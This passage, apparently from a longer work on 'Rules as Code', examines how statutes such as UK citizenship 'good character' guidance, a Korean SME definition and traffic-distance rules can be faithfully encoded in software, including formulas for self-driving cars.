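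Several refugees challenged the guidance in court. On 30 April 2026, before the hearing, the Home Office replaced version 6 with version 7. It also withdrew its refusals of three claimants so it could reconsider their cases. Four claims had lost their purpose, and the High Court let the claimants withdraw them on 9 June.

The court decided the fifth claim, brought by Ahmed Alibiari, on 30 June. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Weekly Round Up* (2026), the court held that the Home Secretary was entitled to treat illegal entry as "normally" showing a lack of good character. Gherson's *High Court upholds Home Office’s ‘good character’ policy of refusing citizenship* reports that the court left it to the Home Secretary, not judges, to set the standard of conduct expected of new citizens. The judges accepted that some people are not responsible for entering illegally but, according to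 Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down important judgment on “good character” policy* (2026), did not think the guidance had to mention this when describing what illegal entry normally indicates. In July, *Divisional Court Rules on Home Office Good Character Citizenship Policy* (2026), by Alibiari's solicitors Duncan Lewis, said that he intended to seek permission to appeal.

The judgment was about version 6. Version 7 keeps the rule but tells caseworkers to normally disregard an illegal entry outside the person's control, as when traffickers brought them to the UK. Caseworkers also must not refuse a refugee solely for an illegal entry to which the refugee would have had a legal defence. That defence depends on whether the refugee went to the authorities "without delay" and had "good cause" for entering illegally. The Home Office added a rule to make "good character" more precise,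 and then needed more undefined conditions to make the rule fair.

### Encoding a statute that has not changed

In 1983, a programmer who replaced "good character" with 60 rules about convictions and debts would have been making law, like the programmer who replaced "reasonable" with a speed. The Act, however, gives the decision to the Home Secretary, and the court has accepted that she may set the expected standard. Her guidance is still not quite a rule, because caseworkers have to consider every application individually and the chief caseworker can approve exceptions. One example in the guidance is an applicant in their late sixties who received a two-year prison sentence more than 40 years ago and has stayed out of trouble since.

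A program that ignored the word "normally" would therefore be wrong:

```
IF    the applicant entered the UK illegally
AND   the application date is 10 February 2025 or later
THEN  the applicant is not of good character
```

The program would reject a trafficking victim whom the guidance protects and would never refer anyone to the chief caseworker. Its last line should be that the Home Office will normally refuse the application unless a caseworker finds a reason to make an exception.

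The Imperial College program's conditional answer remained as accurate after the February 2025 guidance as before, but it became less helpful. The refugee who arrived in the lorry would get the same answer on 9 and 10 February, although her chances had changed completely.

Routen and Bench-Capon's advice on maintaining programs suggests a way to provide both kinds of information. They described a pension for people who were over pensionable age (65 for men and 60 for women) on 5 July 1948. In August 1978, an expert might have summarised this as a pension for men over 95 and women over 90, but a program containing that summary would have been wrong within a year. They recommended encoding each provision in its own words and keeping definitions separate, so that a programmer can change a definition without having to find every rule that depends on it.

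For naturalisation, the programmer could keep the Act's condition as it stands and put the guidance in a separate part of the program, labelled with its version. The output might read "The Home Secretary may naturalise this applicant if satisfied of her good character; under version 7, caseworkers normally refuse people who entered illegally." When version 8 is issued, only the guidance part would need to change.

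That part of the program would have to keep track of dates. The guidance counts back ten years from the date of the decision for illegal working, but from the date of the application for deception. The illegal-entry rule depends on when the person applied. The three reconsidered applicants had applied under version 6 but were due new decisions after version 7 had replaced it. The same facts could therefore produce different advice depending on how long an application waited for a decision.

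Section 1(1) contains no phrase as vague as "good character", but its results can still change when its wording does not. It makes a baby a citizen if a parent is "settled", and other laws determine who can settle. The Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026) announced in November that migrants would have to earn the right to stay permanently, instead of receiving it almost automatically after five years. If parents take longer to settle as a result, some babies who would have been citizens at birth under the earlier settlement rules will not be. The 1983 program would handle these cases correctly as long as it checked whether a parent was settled, but a program that checked instead whether a parent had lived in the UK for five years would wrongly treat these babies as citizens.

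## Publishing legislation as code: how much of the text can be encoded

The Imperial College group began work after Parliament had passed the Nationality Act, so the gaps they found stayed in the law. Governments with "Rules as Code" programmes want to write at least some of the code while a law is still a draft, and some want to publish it alongside the text. How much of a law they can reliably encode depends partly on how much of the text consists of phrases like "good character". Researchers have tried to measure that share. It also depends on whether programmers encode the rest correctly, and a study of Korean company law shows that precise wording doesn't guarantee correct code.

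### What the programmes do

Laurence Diver (not Colin Diver, who wrote about airline pilots) reports in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that people who use the label "Rules as Code" have not settled what it means. He arranges the projects by how much they could change the law.

The most modest efforts to publish legislation as code only tag the text. The UK's legislation website publishes most statutes in a format that lets software find a particular section or show the wording in force on a given date. The tags mark where a section begins and ends but don't encode what it requires.

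Other projects use code as a drafting aid. New Zealand's Better Rules project put policy officials, legislative drafters, programmers and service designers in one team to develop a law's text and its code together. Parliament would still pass ordinary text, but the team could catch a broken cross-reference or an impossible condition beforehand. The project's report accepted that not all rules are suitable for machines, and one of the project's experiments covered only one part of one piece of legislation.

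The most ambitious projects run the code on real cases. The Dutch tax authority calculates tax with rules written in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule states a result and the conditions for it. In Catala, a programming language designed for French tax law, a lawyer and a programmer write the code together, placing each piece next to the provision it implements. Heydari and Leowald (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that encoding French family benefits in Catala exposed a mistake in software that was already calculating them. A few advocates want "digital-first" laws, where the code is the official version and a computer generates the readable text from it.

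Denmark instead changes the law to make it easier to encode faithfully. Its policy is that laws should use simple rules and unambiguous terms whenever possible, so that officials need less discretion and computers can process more cases. Such rules can be over- and under-inclusive in the same way as the pilots' age limit.

Programs that run on real cases usually encode tax or benefits law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that tax software works because the inputs are mostly dates and amounts, the reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and the facts are already in digital records that link back to documents. When the software gives an illegal result, it is usually because the user put a transaction in the wrong accounting category, not because the calculation was wrong.

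The DAPRECO project tried a much harder text. It encoded provisions of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules that define when one thing counts as another.

### Counting the open terms

*The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) also used the GDPR, along with three other texts, to measure how much of a law might resist automation. It defined "open texture" far more broadly than Waismann did, to include ambiguity, vagueness, missing detail and contested ideas such as justice. So it mostly counted words that are already vague or call for judgement, not words whose meaning might become unclear in an unforeseen case.

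In their model, internal and external forces can shift a term between settled and open. Internal forces come from the words themselves, such as "appropriate", which is open before anybody argues about it. External forces come from people with the time and money to bring a challenge, or from authorities that issue a definition. For example, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had to interpret "while driving" after a driver unbuckled a seat belt at a red light and then buckled it again. It held that the phrase covered the stop at the light.

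How easily the lever moves depends on lateral forces, which are the merit of a challenge and how much society cares about the issue. In Texas, police ticketed a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant for using a lane reserved for cars with more than one occupant. The US Supreme Court had just overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and she argued that her unborn child now counted as a second person. Before the law on abortion changed, hardly anyone would have thought the traffic rule unclear.

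Guitton and colleagues tested only the internal forces. Their study had 26 participants, and the main test used 20 law students working in pairs. Each pair read about 5,000 words from the GDPR, a parallel directive for law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The students listed every open term, guided by four questions, such as whether a word has a broad range of meanings or expresses a value. Each student then saw the words that only their partner had listed and decided whether to add them.

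Working alone, the students agreed only a little better than chance, with an average score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average rose to 0.70 after the second round, which was a less demanding test because it is easier to accept a partner's suggestion than to find the same word independently. To check that students were not approving words carelessly, Guitton and colleagues compared the reasons students gave in the two rounds and found a similar mix. But students who deferred to their partners might have given similar reasons too.

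The students also rated how open each term was, from 1 to 5. In the second round, partners' ratings of the same term differed by an average of 1.26 points, not much less than the 1.6 expected if both had picked at random. Guitton and colleagues nevertheless considered the ratings close.

They then counted the clauses that contained at least one open term. They did this twice, using the students' final list and an earlier one that two other students and two of the researchers had compiled:

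| Text | Clauses flagged by the earlier list | Clauses flagged by the students' list |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 61% | 65% |
| Law enforcement directive | 63% | 68% |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | 70% | 74% |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 41% | 54% |
| All four | 60% | 66% |

The result depends on how many people have to agree that a word is open. For the GDPR, the share is 48% when a word counts only if both partners found it independently, and about 75% when one student's opinion is enough. Guitton and colleagues chose these texts because they expected them to contain many open terms, so the share would probably be much lower for a tax code.

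A flagged clause may still be encodable. A program can represent the clause's structure and ask a person about the open term, as in the Jersey project's example of reasonable force. Some flagged terms are hardly open. The students' list includes "month" because months have between 28 and 31 days, but a legislature can easily deal with that. Under the German Civil Code, as Heydari and Leowald describe, a one-month period started by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that is a weekend or a holiday. In 2026, 28 February was a Saturday, so the period ended on Monday 2 March.

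An unflagged clause can also be hard to encode. Neither list includes "controller", the GDPR's word for an organisation responsible for processing personal data, but the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide how far the term extends. It held that a controller can be an organisation that sets parameters for the processing without handling any of the data. Reading the text alone also wouldn't reveal an exception based on a rule's purpose, such as one for Fuller's memorial truck.

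Language models could search far more legislation than students can. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed using them to find open terms. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a similar exercise on 20 Greek laws, in which the model Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities, most often vague phrases such as "exceptional circumstances".

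The accuracy of such a model is hard to judge because the 2024 experiment produced no single correct list to compare its output with. A model that perfectly reproduced one student's first list would have scored only 0.24 on average against the partner's. A long list with some false alarms may still be useful to a drafter, because checking a flagged word takes less time than searching the whole text.

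### A definition made of thresholds

Korean law defines a small or medium enterprise mostly by numbers. A firm's average revenue over three years must be within the ceiling for its industry, and its total assets must be below 500 billion won. Ownership tests also exclude members of large business groups. Firms that qualify get advantages in tax, finance and public procurement.

Jinhyung Bae encoded this definition by hand for *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, published in November 2026. Researchers usually grade such programs against the answers of someone who has read the same law, often the programmer. A program can then score well because it shares the grader's misreading. Bae instead compared the program's answers with what 1,677 listed companies said about their own status in annual reports for 2015 to 2023.

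The program's answers matched 89.1% of the 10,901 statements. Answering "yes" for every company would have matched about 66%. Among firms whose revenue was within 20% of the ceiling, the program's match rate fell to 76.8%.

Some of the disagreements may be the companies' mistakes, because companies can misjudge their own status and auditors do not check these statements. Bae examined 60 disagreements and found that about a third seemed to result from the program's omission of the ownership tests. Another 27% seemed to involve periods of protection that companies had used before the data began. In this sample, missing information explained more of the errors than misreading of the law did.

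### Precise words and the wrong date

On 1 January 2015 Korea replaced its old tests, based on employees and capital, with the revenue test. A transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if they failed the new one. Firms that outgrew the definition could also normally keep their status for a three-year grace period, which Korea extended to five years in 2024. A simplified program for the years that Bae studied looks like this:

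```
IF       average revenue is within the industry's ceiling
AND      total assets are below 500 billion won
AND      the firm passes the ownership tests
THEN     the firm is an SME

ELSE IF  the firm was an SME under the pre-2015 rules
AND      the date is between 1 January 2015 and 31 March 2018
THEN     the firm is an SME

ELSE IF  the firm is in its three-year grace period
THEN     the firm is an SME

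ELSE     the firm is not an SME
```

The second block is as precise as a speed limit, but it is easy to leave out. Bae's program agreed with 83% to 86% of the companies' statements in each year from 2015 to 2017 when the block was left out, and with 89% to 90% when it was included. The exact ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to all earlier years, only 3.5% of the size decisions changed, and agreement with the companies rose by half a percentage point.

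One reason for errors is that Korean amending laws put transitional provisions in addenda, which the official website prints at the foot of the statute or decree and never merges into the main text. A programmer who encodes only the definition will miss them. Encoding everything on the page also causes errors, because the website keeps addenda that expired years ago.

The provision also depends on whether a firm was an SME under the pre-2015 rules, which this year's accounts don't show. A program needs either those repealed rules or a record of the firm's old status.

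Selecting the text in force on the day of a decision isn't reliable either. The American tax authority publishes many of the amounts for each tax year in the preceding autumn. A program that looks in December 2021 for the latest document will find the amounts for 2022 and wrongly apply them to 2021. In Bae's test on 2,000 invented tax returns, using the previous year's amounts changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them.

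Language models can make the same mistake. Bae had four models write code for the Korean definition from different selections of the law. For the firms the transitional provision protected, Claude Opus 5.5's code agreed with 94% of the 2015 statements when the model was given the provision, and 35% when it was given only the main articles and the ceilings.

Even programmers who have every provision can disagree about how two provisions fit together. The second paragraph of the transitional provision says that the firms it protects "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the article that creates the grace period. This could mean that a firm cannot have both protections at once, so its three-year grace period starts when the transitional protection ends, or that the firm never gets a grace period. On the first reading, a firm above the ceilings remains an SME until March 2021, while on the second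 it loses that status in April 2018.

The paragraph is ambiguous rather than vague, because it has two readings, and each produces a definite result for every firm. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settled which one is correct. The readings produced different results for 189 of the companies' statements. Of those, 130 matched the reading without a grace period, which a practising lawyer also preferred.

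The statements are some evidence for that reading, since a company that gives up its SME status loses valuable benefits. Many of the companies that continued to claim it merely repeated the previous year's sentence. But a court could disagree with most of the companies. The evidence is also fragile, because the companies appeared almost evenly split until Bae corrected mistakes in the software that extracted the statements from the reports.

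### Three ways to treat an open term

A programmer who reaches an unsettled term can fix one reading, encode only a "safe harbour" of clear cases or leave the provision out. (The Imperial College program's conditional answer was a fourth approach.) Suppose that a statute requires a public office to answer requests "within a reasonable time". The treatments give different results for replies that took five days, 40 days and three years:

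| Treatment | Five days | 40 days | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law itself | In time | For a court to judge | Late |
| Fix a limit of 30 days | In time | Late | Late |
| Safe harbour of ten days | In time | Refer to a person | Refer to a person |
| Leave the provision out | No breach reported | No breach reported | No breach reported |

Fixing a limit of 30 days makes the encoding unfaithful, because the program then decides the 40-day case, which the law left to a court. The encoding would be faithful if someone with the authority had already set the limit, as the German Civil Code did for periods measured in months.

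Bae's program uses only one reading of the Korean paragraph, which denies the protected firms a grace period. Its overall agreement with the companies is 89.1%, compared with 88.5% under the other reading. The difference is small, but the choice of reading determines the status of 78 firms for up to three years. Bae reported results under both readings, and a program could similarly give those firms both answers and all other firms one answer.

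The safe harbour passes the faithful-encoding test if ten days is clearly reasonable under the existing law. Referring the three-year delay to a person is unnecessary but does little harm. If someone later changes "refer to a person" to "late", perhaps to reduce referrals, the safe harbour becomes a ten-day limit and the program is no longer faithful. A legislature can also enact a safe harbour by declaring that any reply within ten days is in time, and then the programmer doesn't have to judge which cases are clear.

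A program that leaves out a provision behaves as if everyone complied with it. This can make a large difference, as it did with the ownership tests that Bae omitted. Companies in officially designated business groups made 333 of the statements and claimed SME status in only 12 of them, but the program classified them as SMEs in 136.

Leaving out an evaluative provision can also make a program reject cases the law allows. German hospitals need a minimum volume of certain procedures, but a hospital below the threshold may still be allowed to perform them, which can depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae found that the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34% to 64% over the period studied. A program that checked only the threshold would have wrongly rejected all of these entitled sites, so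 its error rate for sites below the threshold would have risen by the same amount even if its code had stayed the same.

An omission is much less harmful if the program discloses it. If the program has not checked a firm's ownership, it can accurately report "This firm passes the size tests; ownership not checked", but "This firm is an SME" may be false. A program that discloses its omissions adds no answers of its own, though it leaves out some that the law provides. Of the three treatments, the safe harbour comes closest to being faithful to the law, provided the office has enough staff to handle the referrals.

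### Should governments encode what they can?

*Implementing Computational Law* argues for encoding only law that "can be formalized" and "should be executable", and considers this feasible for tax, financial regulation, data protection and rules for operating machines. Data protection is a doubtful choice because well over half of the GDPR's clauses contained a flagged term. The paper also tested whether GPT-4 could translate law into code, and three of its four translations ran without errors but encoded the wrong rule.

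Newer models translate much better. When Bae gave Gemini 3.8 Flash exactly the right Korean provisions, its code matched Bae's reading in 98.9% of cases. But the code agreed with the companies only 89% of the time, about as often as Bae's program did. If models can easily produce code that matches a chosen reading, who chooses the reading and whether anyone can challenge it become more important.

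Heydari and Leowald would have computers calculate the answer only for what they call bound determinations, such as deadlines, tax and eligibility. They cite a professional insurer in Oregon's figure that missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims against lawyers. For questions that call for judgement, their proposed system would check only the structure of an argument. If a legal test has five factors, for example, the system could ensure that a lawyer had considered all five, but not that the lawyer was right about any of them.

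Heydari and Leowald expect the first category to grow as courts decide more cases. Suppose a court bans mopeds from the park because they are motorised and dangerously fast, even though people ride them for fun. A later court would then have to ban a motor scooter that is equally dangerous. They accept that an ambulance would still be an open case, because it introduces a reason that no earlier court had weighed. Precedents can also unsettle a term, as the driver in Texas hoped, so the law may become easier to encode over time, but not steadily.

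Laurence Diver objects that encoding can fix a law's meaning before the people affected can dispute it. Someone has to interpret a written rule before it has any effect, and that person can be persuaded to read it differently. Code that enforces a rule takes effect immediately, and the interpretation inside it is hard to see.

His example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that claimants manage online. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the software's version of the rules differed in places from the legislation. The software also left officials little room for workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when that would be fair. The charity did not think digital systems had to work this way, and blamed some of the problems on design choices.

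Diver also fears that encoding will influence which laws governments make. The Better Rules team found rules difficult to encode when the policy had not been developed with code in mind. If ministers respond by preferring policies that are easy to encode, they may neglect problems that need case-by-case judgement.

Denis Merigoux, one of Catala's creators, accepts encoding in principle. In *Scoping AI & Law Projects* (2023), however, he objects to putting lawmakers, officials and the people they regulate in one team to write both a law and the system that enforces it. Their interests often conflict, and he thinks the separation of powers exists partly to manage such conflicts. He also doubts that anyone can build a single model of the law that works for every purpose. Real applications must handle rounding and missing data, which can change the answer, and there is no good way to evaluate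 a model with no particular use. Catala avoids much of this second problem by focusing narrowly on calculations.

Supporters of encoding can reply that someone always has to choose a reading, and that code at least records the choice. A Korean official who refused a firm its grace period in 2018 might never have noticed that the paragraph had another meaning. Bae had to notice the ambiguity, recorded the choice and could test both readings on thousands of records. Diver accepts much of this for drafting. If encoding removes a contradiction before a law passes, people can still argue about the final text, and courts have more time for disputes that matter.

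Diver's best answer is that a programmer can read the choice recorded in the code, but a benefit claimant usually sees only the result. A misreading written into a program can also affect every claimant in the country on the same day, while an official's misreading affects only the cases that official handles. Diver therefore argues that code should never have legal force, and that any advice it gives should carry a clear warning that it is only one interpretation. He adds that under digital-first law, if judges filled a gap in the code with a written judgment, a government programmer would have to interpret that judgment to update the code, and would in practice have the last word.

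This objection is weak against a program that calculates German deadlines, because anybody can check its answer against a few short provisions and a calendar. It is stronger against the Korean program, even though that law consists almost entirely of dates and amounts. A government that encoded one reading of the disputed paragraph could take SME status away from 78 listed firms without telling them that another reading existed. It could avoid this by using the program only for the other 1,599 and writing to the 78 to explain which reading it had applied and how to challenge it.

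## Automated driving: a safe distance and a careful driver

The Korean government could set 78 disputed firms aside and write to them. Software that drives a car cannot postpone decisions this way, because it has to choose a distance from the vehicle ahead many times a second, even where the law requires only that the distance be reasonable.

Iowa Code's *Following too closely* (2025) prohibits drivers from following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent" and requires them to have "due regard" for the speed of the vehicles, the traffic and the condition of the highway. The section has been in the state's code since 1939. It gives no distance in feet or seconds, so a police officer decides whether a driver was too close, and a court can disagree.

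The engineers who write a car's software have to choose the following distance before the car reaches the road. Like a human driver choosing a gap, they aren't making law, because a court may later find the distance too short. But if someone treats the engineers' figure as settling the legal question, for example by programming cameras to fine everyone who follows more closely, the figure replaces the legal standard.

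### A formula for the safe gap

The best-known attempt to calculate the safe distance comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They described it as a mathematical version of one interpretation of the duty of care, the same duty that juries apply to drivers at railway crossings. RSS covers cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and its simplest rule is that a car must not hit the one in front.

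The rule imagines the worst that could reasonably happen. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car, until both have stopped. The gap is safe if the cars still haven't touched:

```
d =  v_rear × t  +  ½ × a × t²
     +  (v_rear + a × t)² / (2 × b_rear)
     −  v_front² / (2 × b_front)
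```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `d` | Smallest safe gap between the two bumpers | To be calculated |
| `v_rear`, `v_front` | Speeds of the two cars | 30 metres a second each (67 miles an hour) |
| `t` | Response time of the rear car | 1 second |
| `a` | Most that the rear car might accelerate while responding | 2 metres per second squared |
| `b_rear` | Least that the rear car will brake after responding | 4 or 6 metres per second squared |
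| `b_front` | Most that the front car might brake | 8 metres per second squared |

The first line of the formula is the distance the rear car covers while responding, the next is the distance it needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops. (If the total is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.) With the values in the table:

```
                              b_rear = 4    b_rear = 6
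Rear car responds                31.0 m        31.0 m
Rear car brakes to a stop       128.0 m        85.3 m
Front car brakes to a stop      −56.3 m       −56.3 m
Smallest safe gap               102.8 m        60.1 m
```

The gap is about 103 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 and about 60 metres if it brakes at 6.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that a car following the rule will never hit the one in front, as long as the model's assumptions hold. Suppose a safe gap becomes too short. The rear car may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at `b_rear` or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows enough room for this, so the cars can't collide while it happens, and the same reasoning applies to whatever happens afterwards. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than `b_front` or reverses.

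### Who chooses the numbers

Nobody disputes the physics in the formula. The legal argument over what is "reasonable and prudent" has moved into the values that someone types in, and modest changes to them make a large difference:

| Assumptions, with both cars at 30 metres a second | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 6 | 60 m |
| Rear car brakes at 4 | 103 m |
| Rear car brakes at 4, front car might brake at 10 | 114 m |
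| Rear car brakes at 4 and takes 1.6 seconds to respond | 132 m |
| Rear car brakes at 4, front car might stop instantly | 159 m |

The values 4 and 6 are the least braking that the software is set to apply in an emergency, and the same car's brakes may be capable of both. A higher value allows a shorter gap but means harsher braking for the passengers and less warning for the driver behind.

The braking value for the front car is a guess. If that car can brake at 10, a gap of 60 metres based on an assumed value of 8 could be 11 metres too short. Assuming the worst would be safer but would waste road space. If every car is five metres long and leaves the smallest safe gap, one lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour with gaps of 60 metres, 1,000 with gaps of 103 and only 660 with gaps of 159. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and argued that regulators should set the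 values, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. They said the values could differ for humans and computers, and for dry, wet and icy roads.

Until a regulator sets the values in the RSS formulas, the developer has to. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translated parts of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. An engineer has no special authority to draw that line. As with the burden, probability and loss in *Carroll Towing*, agreeing on the formula doesn't settle which values to use.

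Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, who encode traffic rules at the Technical University of Munich, object that the RSS rules have no legal basis. A court could still treat compliance with RSS as evidence of reasonable care, as American courts do with other technical standards, but it would not have to accept the developer's numbers.

The formula also leaves out the surrounding traffic, which Iowa's law includes. It uses both cars' speeds, and the condition of the highway can affect its braking values. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 103 metres on a busy motorway, and another driver moves in 60 metres ahead at the same speed. The gap is now too short, so the car must brake firmly, slowing from 30 to about 25 metres a second before the formula is satisfied again. The drivers behind have to slow down too. If this happens every few minutes, a court might reasonably think that a shorter gap would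 have been more prudent.

### Writing traffic rules in temporal logic

The formula gives the safe gap at one moment, but a traffic rule applies throughout a journey and often depends on what happened earlier. Researchers therefore write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always", "until" and "within the last three seconds" to ordinary logic.

Germany's road traffic regulation shows why these are useful. Section 4(1) requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough back to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. Here is a simplified version with an invented allowance for cars that cut in:

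```
ALWAYS:
IF    another car is ahead in the same lane
AND   it has not cut in within the last 3 seconds
THEN  the gap is at least d
```

A computer can check this against every moment of a recorded drive. The programmer can also use it to make the car reject a planned manoeuvre before carrying it out.

Different rules suit different versions of temporal logic. Linear temporal logic expresses the order of events, metric temporal logic adds durations such as the three seconds, and signal temporal logic can measure how badly a car breaks a rule. If the rule requires a gap of 103 metres, a car that leaves 95 metres breaks it by 8, which is less serious than breaking it by 50.

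This program contains several decisions that the regulation doesn't make. Somebody has to choose the braking values behind `d` and decide whether a car with two wheels over the line is "in the same lane". The three seconds are a guess at how long a careful driver would take to restore the gap. The program omits the words "as a rule", which leave room for exceptions that the regulation doesn't list. The same section also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a "compelling reason", which is undefined.

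Researchers have nevertheless encoded a good deal of traffic law. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) encoded a set of rules for dual carriageways and tested it on a public dataset of recorded traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues list work on safe distance, changing lanes, overtaking, two-way roads, motorways and junctions. The rules in these areas all depend heavily on positions, speeds and the order of events, which sensors can measure.

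Much of this work simplified the law by relying on its text alone. Of the nine earlier papers that Maierhofer and colleagues cite, only two used court decisions and advice from lawyers. A formula based only on the text can omit what the courts have added, just as a program based on one statute can omit a defence found elsewhere.

Unwritten expectations are even harder to write as code. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) counts as "rules of the road" both traffic laws and informal and cultural expectations of reasonable driving. A programmer can write a formula for such an expectation, such as not obstructing traffic, but has no official text to check it against.

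Recent work builds on the same method. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model makes driving decisions, uses a temporal-logic version of the German safe-distance rule and assumes limits on how hard each car can brake. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys ways to use such formulas throughout a car's software, from recognising what is on the road to choosing a path.

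Other researchers want language models to write the formulas. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that translates traffic rules from ordinary language into metric temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates them into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. This could save a lot of work, but translating "reasonable and prudent" into a distance requires choosing the distance, and a model has no more authority to do that than the engineer had.

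Rules can also conflict, since a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* describes one solution, a logic in which exceptions can override a general rule. Another solution is to rank the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues suggest that keeping clear of pedestrians could take priority over staying in lane. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies a strict ranking. The software looks for the path that least violates the most important rule and considers the next rule only to break a tie.

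A strict ranking of rules can produce odd results. Suppose that passing pedestrians with two metres to spare ranks above staying in lane, and that a car on a narrow street has two possible paths. One stays in lane and leaves 1.4 metres, while the other crosses well into the opposite lane and leaves 1.5. The software would cross the line to gain ten centimetres. A human driver might well stay in lane. Traffic laws rarely specify how far a driver may break one rule to comply better with another.

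In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues argue that developers can fully control whether an automated vehicle complies with traffic rules, unless other road users break them. That is plausible once someone has written a rule as a formula, but the formula may not match the law. If developers write Iowa's law as a fixed distance of 60 metres, a car that always keeps 60 metres back complies with the formula, but a court could still find that distance imprudent on a wet night.

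### The British benchmark

Britain has kept a broad standard for automated driving as a whole. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely" and "legally". The Act defines these as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle can therefore meet the legal requirement without perfect compliance, whereas a single lapse would violate a formula that begins with "always".

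The Act also requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that they make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Vehicle Certification Agency will consider the statement when it authorises vehicles, and another regulator will consider it once they are in use.

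The statement is still a draft in late 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published on 17 June, proposed ten principles and set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, no higher. The consultation closed on 9 September. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, reported that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027. Parliament must approve it before it takes effect. The department expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

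Companies are testing driverless cars in London. As of October, they had not launched passenger services there, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee heard that cars that hesitate or manoeuvre unexpectedly could cause danger and congestion, so extra caution is not always an improvement.

Most of the ten principles describe behaviour in broad terms. Vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards in a "timely and contextually appropriate" way, maintain "safe margins" and behave predictably. A program could check whether a car obeys a numerical speed limit, but none of the principles gives the size of a safe margin. A developer who chose 60 metres and one who chose 103 could each argue that their car met the standard.

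The benchmark also leaves open which drivers to use for comparison. The draft specifies that any human data should come from comparable places, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, paying attention and following the rules. That excludes drunk drivers, but not sober drivers who are barely competent. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its tests of automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver more specifically, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An assessor can find such people and watch them drive, though someone still has to judge whether the car drives as well as they do.

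### Should the benchmark be more precise?

People who want more precision mostly argue that different assessors will interpret "careful and competent" differently. An earlier Department for Transport call for evidence received 80 responses, and some respondents objected that the phrase is not an objective measure and that court decisions on careless driving provide no absolute standard. Cycling UK (2022) feared that the phrase would carry over inconsistencies from the Road Traffic Act 1988, which uses similar words to define driving offences. In *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, a study for the department, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark lacks a clear definition.

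Developers want a clear standard to build to. ITS UK (2025), which represents transport technology companies, argued that a consistent benchmark would reduce delays and stop assessors from each defining safety in their own way. Its later *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) calls the draft a sensible foundation but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics. APIL, the injury lawyers' association, also wants objective metrics, so the demand doesn't come only from companies that may want an easy test.

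CIHT, which represents highways and transport professionals, makes two requests that are easy to confuse, one for a higher standard and one for more precision. It wants automated vehicles to be better than careful and competent drivers and to cause significantly fewer deaths and serious injuries. That would raise the standard without making it any clearer, just as a standard could be precise and still be very low. CIHT's request for precision is for more detail on how the government will apply the principles.

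The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision figures are also available too late, because the government has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has driven very far.

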